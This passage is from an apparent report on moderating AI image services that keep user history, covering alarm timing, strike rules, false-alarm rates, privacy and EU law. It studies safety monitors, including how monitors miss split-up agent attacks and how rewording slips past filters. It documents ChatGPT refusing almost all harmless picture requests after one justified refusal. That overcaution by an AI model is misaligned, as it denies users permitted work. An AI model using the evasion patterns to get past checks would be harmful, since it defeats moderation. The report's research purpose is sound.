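Even the best method raised a timely alarm on only half of the tasks, and nearly all of the mistimed alarms were early. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. Fixing the threshold in advance lowered the share of timely alarms by about 12 percentage points on average.

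The judge that read the whole history for intent had the best recall but the worst timing. This is partly because it often flagged the user's message immediately before the agent began to act on it, which the benchmark counts as too early. For an image service, that would be the ideal moment, because the picture wouldn't exist yet. If those flags counted as on time, this judge's timing would be close to that of the judge that assessed the agent's actions, which also missed the window more than half the time. Many of the remaining early flags were for preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

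SafeDream scores timing in nearly the opposite way. It gives a monitor credit for each turn between its alarm and the chatbot's first harmful answer, so an alarm at the first message scores highest. A system that does well on this measure could do badly on the October benchmark, so a provider has to decide which measure it prefers before comparing published results.

On an image service, the window for a timely alarm could open with the first request that makes a harmful meaning more likely than a harmless one, and close when the user receives the picture that completes that meaning. In the strip about the refugee family and the pest-control van, the window is a single request, because the alarm would have to come when the user asks for the van and before the picture is delivered. In the split-up agent tasks, the monitors usually missed the window even though its median length was ten messages.

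Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, and the change can be abrupt. In a test of *THRD* (2026), a scoring system for text conversations, nearly every harmless query raised an alarm at a threshold of 1, but fewer than 20% did at a threshold of 2. Attack scores also rose over the conversation. Most were between 2 and 4 on the first turn, but 69.4% were above 4 by the second turn and 91.9% by the fourth. Waiting for a clearer score would help in a text chat whose first answers are harmless, but an image service that waits has already delivered a picture.

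### From warnings to suspended accounts

The timing of an alarm matters less with a graded response, because an early alarm does less harm to an innocent user. Mishra and colleagues suggest a warning, added friction, an entry in an audit log or a switch to a stricter policy. With the running total from the first example, a service could use a stricter picture check once the total reached 1.5, warn the user at 2.0 and block at 2.5. The first user would get the stricter check on the third request, a warning on the fourth and a block on the fifth.

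Users can also learn something from each visible step. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that a service might close an account only after a random number of further queries, so that an attacker can't tell which query triggered the closure. This makes sense against an automated attack on a classifier. But on an image service, the delay would let through more harmful pictures, and a customer whose account was closed by mistake wouldn't know which request to dispute.

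Runway and OpenAI say they already enforce their rules by suspending accounts. Mishra and colleagues mention services that end a session after repeated violations. A company could follow such a rule faithfully without reducing harm much, for instance if most offenders came back under new names.

A strike rule is a crude history score in which each refusal adds a point and nothing takes one away. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests, independently of each other, and the service suspends an account at its third refusal. Someone who sends 80 harmless prompts, the average number of distinct prompts among CivitAI's most consistent repeaters, would have about a 22% chance of suspension. Letting strikes expire would protect such users, but a patient offender could then wait for old strikes to expire.

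The 45% reduction calculated from the Grok data is only a rough estimate of the possible benefit of closing accounts, because it assumes perfect detection and no new accounts. To measure the real effect, a provider could compare how many violating pictures users made after narrowly reaching the suspension threshold with how many users made after narrowly missing it. The count would have to include pictures from any new accounts that suspended users opened, which the provider could sometimes trace through payment details.

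## Costs of keeping a history: wrongful blocking, false alarms and privacy

A system that remembers earlier requests can refuse a harmless one because of something the user did before. A filter that judges each item separately doesn't make this mistake, though it makes many others. Keeping a history also requires the service to store users' requests, some of which are private.

### ChatGPT after a refused request

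*The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) provides the best-documented case of a refusal that seemed to spread to later requests. In 30 sessions conducted by hand on ChatGPT's website on 14 November 2025, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photograph from a property listing and asked ChatGPT to remove the text. ChatGPT refused, as its rules require. It also refused when DeVilling then asked for a new picture of the room that didn't copy the photograph.

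Four harmless requests followed, always in the same order: a modern kitchen, a cozy bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup on a table. ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 requests (96.7%), including the coffee cup every time. In ten control sessions, which began with the harmless requests, it made all 40 pictures. ChatGPT always wrote the short computer program requested at the end of each session, so the problem was limited to pictures.

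One person ran and classified every session, using one interface on one day. The four requests within a session aren't independent, because whatever blocked the kitchen picture probably blocked the bedroom picture too. But the result is still very clear when we count sessions instead of requests. ChatGPT refused at least three of the four pictures in every test session and none in any control session. If the sessions were independent, a split that clean would occur by chance about once in 850 million times.

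The cause is much harder to establish, because the test sessions had an uploaded photograph, a copyright problem and two refusals, and the controls had none of these. In a better control, the tester would upload the same photograph, ask for something permitted, such as a description of the room, and then make the same four requests.

DeVilling suggests that ChatGPT may have set a flag that blocked pictures for the rest of the session, or that the filter may have read the whole conversation and connected the new requests with the old one. Nobody outside OpenAI has observed such a flag, and a strict one would have blocked all 120 pictures, but four got through.

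A third possibility is that a filter with no memory blocked each new request because ChatGPT sent the watermarked photograph along with it. This could have happened if ChatGPT in 2025 had a check similar to OpenAI's current monitor, which OpenAI says checks all text and image input to the image tool. The study would then show a fault in what the chat model sends to the image tool, and would provide little evidence about moderation that uses history.

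ChatGPT gave the earlier requests as the reason in 13 of the 30 sessions. This is weak evidence, because a chat model usually can't inspect the filters around it, and its explanation may be only a guess based on the conversation.

DeVilling also reports that the effect didn't fade within ten minutes, but the timing data are poor. The breakdown by time adds up to 117 refusals instead of 116, and it covers all 120 requests even though DeVilling didn't record times systematically in the first 20 sessions.

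Nobody appears to have published a replication, and OpenAI's 2026 system cards for its image models mention neither a lasting block nor a fix. Users other than DeVilling have described the same pattern, but their posts don't show how common it is or whether it persists. *DALL·E becomes overly sensitive after one blocked image*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, describes a chat that refused harmless prompts after one block, while a new chat accepted the identical prompt.

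Someone who wants to break the rules can easily get around a session-wide block by opening a new chat. DeVilling triggered the refusal in 30 chats without receiving a warning or any account restriction. A new chat works less well for people with long projects. In *Collection of GPT-image-generator 2.0 issues, bugs, and work-around tips* (2026), a user who has built a fictional world with ChatGPT explains that the conversation gives the pictures their continuity, so a fresh chat is no real solution. That user was complaining about picture quality, but a session-wide block would force the same choice between staying in the chat and losing continuity.

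### How many alarms would be false?

A more careful monitor would avoid blocking coffee cups, but it could still raise more false alarms than true ones. The monitor in the picture-story test had a recall of 97.3% and a false-positive rate of 1.82%. If a service applied it to 100,000 sessions, 100 of them harmful, it would catch about 97 of the harmful sessions and wrongly stop about 1,818 of the harmless ones, so only about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

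The real share of harmful sessions is unknown for most services, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Harmful sessions | True alarms per 100,000 sessions | False alarms per 100,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 2,919 | 1,765 | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | 973 | 1,802 | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97 | 1,818 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1,820 | 0.5% |

The figure in the top row is close to the share of Grok's public image conversations in which Fontana and colleagues confirmed NSII, though NSII is a different harm from hateful stories. A private service with stricter rules is probably closer to the bottom row.

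The false-positive rate is uncertain too, because it comes from two false alarms in 110 harmless stories. The plausible range is 0.2% to 6.4%. If 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, about 33% of alarms would be correct at the low end of that range and about 1.5% at the high end. For half of the alarms to be correct, the rate would have to be just under 0.1%. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 3,000 independent harmless sessions without a false alarm.

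A user's risk of getting a false alarm grows with use. If every session carried the same independent risk of 1.82%, someone with 100 harmless sessions a year would have an 84% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, the alarms would cluster among certain users. An illustrator of war histories might get them every week, while a person who draws landscapes might never get one.

### A second check and a milder response

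A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose another judge reviews every flagged session, confirms 90% of the true alarms and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. How much it helps depends on whether the two judges make the same mistakes:

| Procedure | Harmful sessions stopped | Harmless sessions stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 97 | 1,818 | 5% |
| Second judge confirms 5% of false alarms | 88 | 91 | 49% |
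| Second judge confirms 50% of false alarms | 88 | 909 | 9% |

The case in the last row is a realistic danger if both judges are similar language models reading the same prompts. A second judge would be more likely to make different mistakes than the first if it were a person or looked at the finished pictures. However, the second check also dismisses nine or ten of the true alarms.

People can't review every session the monitor flags. If OpenAI's 3 billion pictures a week came from sessions of ten pictures each, the monitor alone would flag about 5.7 million sessions a week. At three minutes per session, checking them would take roughly 7,200 full-time reviewers. If the better of the two automated second checks screened the flagged sessions first, about 670 reviewers would be enough.

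Human review isn't perfect either. When three of the Grok researchers labelled the same 200 conversations, their agreement was about 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Fontana and colleagues caution that one annotator's judgements may not represent the others'.

A milder response leaves the number of false alarms unchanged but makes each one less harmful. If a harmless user loses 20 minutes of work when a session ends, 1,818 false alarms waste about 606 hours. If the service blocks only the latest picture and the user needs a minute to change the request, the total is about 30 hours. Continuing the session also keeps a useful record of the refused request in the monitor's list, whereas a new chat would start with an empty list.

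But the response can't be too mild. A user could dismiss a warning and still generate the last panel of a hateful story, and a stricter check on that panel alone would find nothing wrong with it. The service must at least withhold the picture that completes the harmful meaning.

### Why honest users look evasive

A history often contains refusals, and a monitor may treat them as signs of bad intent. How much a refusal should count depends on how often harmless users get one. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often five image services refused prompts, using 1,800 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 harmful ones. Two of the services refused a harmless request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy structures in the video game Minecraft.

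The last column of this table divides the refusal rate for harmful prompts by the rate for harmless ones:

| Service | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 through the API | 18.5 | 57.2 | 3.1 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 1.7 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9 | 54.6 | 1.5 |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7 | 76.3 | 1.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a safety checker | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

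The ratio shows how much one refusal should change a moderator's estimate that a user has a harmful aim. If 1% of the people who send such risky-looking prompts have a harmful aim, a refusal with a ratio of 1.5 raises the estimate to about 1.5%. Three refusals would raise it to 3.3% if they were independent, and to less if the same word triggered the filter each time. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of harmless prompts about crime and 67% of harmful ones, so a refusal was slight evidence that the prompt was harmless.

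These services are now old, and the researchers chose harmless prompts that were likely to be refused. Ordinary prompts are refused far less often, so refusing one might be stronger evidence of misuse. But a history score would rise mostly for people who work on sensitive subjects, and for them the table is a better guide than the refusal rate for ordinary prompts.

Honest users also have good reason to reword their prompts. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite the harmless prompts about crime and sexual content. Refusals by DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3% for the crime prompts and from 36.5% to 7% for the sexual ones. But only 44% of the rewritten crime prompts and 66% of the sexual ones kept their original meaning, so a user who wanted the original picture would have to try several versions.

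The resulting log shows some refusals, then milder wording, then a picture, the same pattern left by someone evading the filter. Users even advise each other to reword blocked prompts. In *Sensitivity of AI Studio filters to repeated prompts and regenerations*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one person complained that small changes to a blocked prompt led to further blocks, and another recommended changing the wording more. Google's staff could not reproduce the problem. Still, anyone who follows the advice will look more evasive when a monitor compares their requests.

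The service can also cause the extra refusals. After refusing to remove the watermark, ChatGPT sometimes suggested asking for a new picture of the room, which was DeVilling's second request. Users who accepted the suggestion would get another refusal and, under a strike rule, a second strike.

Returning to one subject is equally ambiguous. In *Image generation keeps failing with 'Content blocked'*, another post on Google's forum, Terry_Mingle describes repeated blocks when asking for new poses of a fashion model from an uploaded photograph, and says the poses were modest and meant for a virtual pageant. In the Grok data, a fifth of the confirmed NSII cases also involved a change of pose or camera angle. The number of edits wouldn't distinguish harmless requests from abusive ones, but the finished pictures might, as might evidence that the person in the photograph had agreed.

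A monitor should check whether the latest request would produce what the service refused earlier. A harmless Minecraft scene is still harmless however many times the user has reworded the prompt. Counting attempts takes less computation, but it penalizes users for the filter's mistakes.

### What a service has to keep

Prompts can reveal a person's health, religion, sexuality or politics, and uploads often show other people who have no account with the service and never agreed to its terms. How much a service must store depends on what it wants the history for. Plausible minimums would be:

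| Purpose | What the service keeps | For how long | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a harmful combination in one chat | Prompts, uploads and perhaps pictures | While the chat is active | The chat |
| Recognizing a refused photograph that someone submits again | A fingerprint of the photograph | Days | Nobody |
| Suspending repeat offenders | Dates and types of confirmed violations | Months | The account |
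| Deciding an appeal | The requests and pictures behind the decision | Until the appeal ends | The account |

Much of this requires only short retention. A service could delete the monitor's copy of a harmless session when the session ends and keep only flged sessions for possible appeals. With 1 harmful session in 1,000, it would then keep 1.9% of all sessions. But 95% of those would be harmless sessions flagged by mistake, so most of the people who lost privacy would be innocent. A quick second check would help here too, because the service could delete the sessions that the check cleared.

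Records without names or account numbers protect users better, and TwinGate showed that a system can connect related text requests without knowing who sent them. But a service can't use such records to suspend users. In the Grok study, a small group of repeat requesters accounted for more than half of the confirmed cases. Without a record of which requests came from the same person, one person with 34 cases would look the same as 34 people with one each. Even without an account number, a prompt isn't anonymous if it contains a name or describes someone recognizable.

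Another idea is to calculate the risk score on the user's device and send only the result. This does less for privacy than it would in a private messaging app, because the image service must receive the prompt anyway to make the picture, but the service would not need to store old requests. However, users could delete the score or alter the software on their devices, and API customers may not have the provider's app. The provider could sign the record to make changes detectable, but a user who deleted it would still look like a newcomer.

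Some customers may not accept any storage. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) lists an OpenAI announcement from 19 August titled "Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models". A provider that keeps nothing after answering a request can still check the conversation that arrives with it, but can't build an account history from those requests.

### Profiling and automated decisions in EU law

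The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data and limits how much is used and how long it is kept to what the purpose requires. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person, for example their behaviour or reliability. This definition almost certainly covers a running risk score attached to an account, though arguably not a filter that assesses a single picture.

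Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human review and contest the decision.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of the EU's privacy regulators, covers online moderation in its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025). According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, the draft treats suspending an account or removing content as a possible decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Refusing one picture of a coffee cup probably isn't significant enough to count, but suspending a designer who needs the account for work may well be. It would be sensible to let software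 withhold pictures and have a person decide on suspensions.

The draft also covers platforms that search for illegal content on their own initiative. Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* reports that such searches should generally rest on the platform's "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires weighing those interests against the user's. This only partly fits image generators, because their providers also forbid many legal pictures. The law firm Reed Smith advises companies that use scoring or systematic monitoring to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to users. That advice would apply to an account-level risk score, which would involve both scoring and monitoring.

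The Digital Services Act doesn't override these rules. EDRi (2025), a network of civil-liberties groups, asked the EDPB to stress that complying with the act doesn't by itself make data use lawful or proportionate. X, for example, couldn't justify keeping every user's requests indefinitely only by citing its duty to reduce risks. The EDPB adopted the final guidelines on 17 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The analyses above concern the 2025 draft, so some details may have changed.

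### Limits on what the history can do

Many of these problems arise when a service applies a user's history too broadly. The most useful limit is probably to apply it only to related requests. After refusing to remove a watermark from a photograph, the service could apply extra scrutiny to requests that involve the same photograph or seek the same result, but treat a request for a picture of a coffee cup as it would in a new chat. It could recognize the photograph using image fingerprints like those in the previous section.

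DeVilling's requests would make a good test of this approach. A well-designed monitor should allow all 120 harmless pictures and still refuse reworded attempts to remove the watermark. Reporting only one of these results would be misleading, because a monitor could pass the first part by keeping no history or the second by blocking everything.

A subject limit can miss harm that comes from combining different subjects. In the earlier comic strip, the pest-control van and the refugee family are separate subjects, but showing them together is harmful. A service would still have to check the whole session for harmful combinations, while using past refusals only against requests for the same thing.

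Decay gradually helps people who were refused by mistake or have since moved on, and a reset helps them immediately. Users can already reset session-level checks as often as they like by starting a new chat, but they lose their work in progress. A service could offer a button that clears past refusals from the monitor's record and leaves the conversation intact. Limiting its use to a few times a month would stop people from pressing it after every block, though the service would have to keep a count for each account.

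Users also need to know when the history caused a block. Otherwise they may keep rewording a prompt that has nothing wrong with it, which adds refusals to their record. DeVilling notes that ChatGPT sometimes suggested trying a different prompt when only a new chat would have helped. With a message such as "this chat contains an earlier refused request", an honest user would know to open a new chat. An evasive user would too, but that workaround is already widely known.

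Appeals work better for suspensions than for blocked pictures, because few people will wait days for a single picture. OpenAI tells users who think it wrongly blocked a prompt to contact support. In *TO OPENAI*, a thread on the company's forum, a subscriber complained of having no answer after four days. A suspended user might tolerate a wait of a few days if a person then examined the case properly.

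That person would need the requests and pictures that led to the decision. A stored score of 3.0 doesn't show whether the user tried five times to make an abusive picture or redrew a hand five times. If the appeal succeeds, the service should restore the account and remove the mistaken refusals from the score. Otherwise those refusals would still count toward the next suspension.
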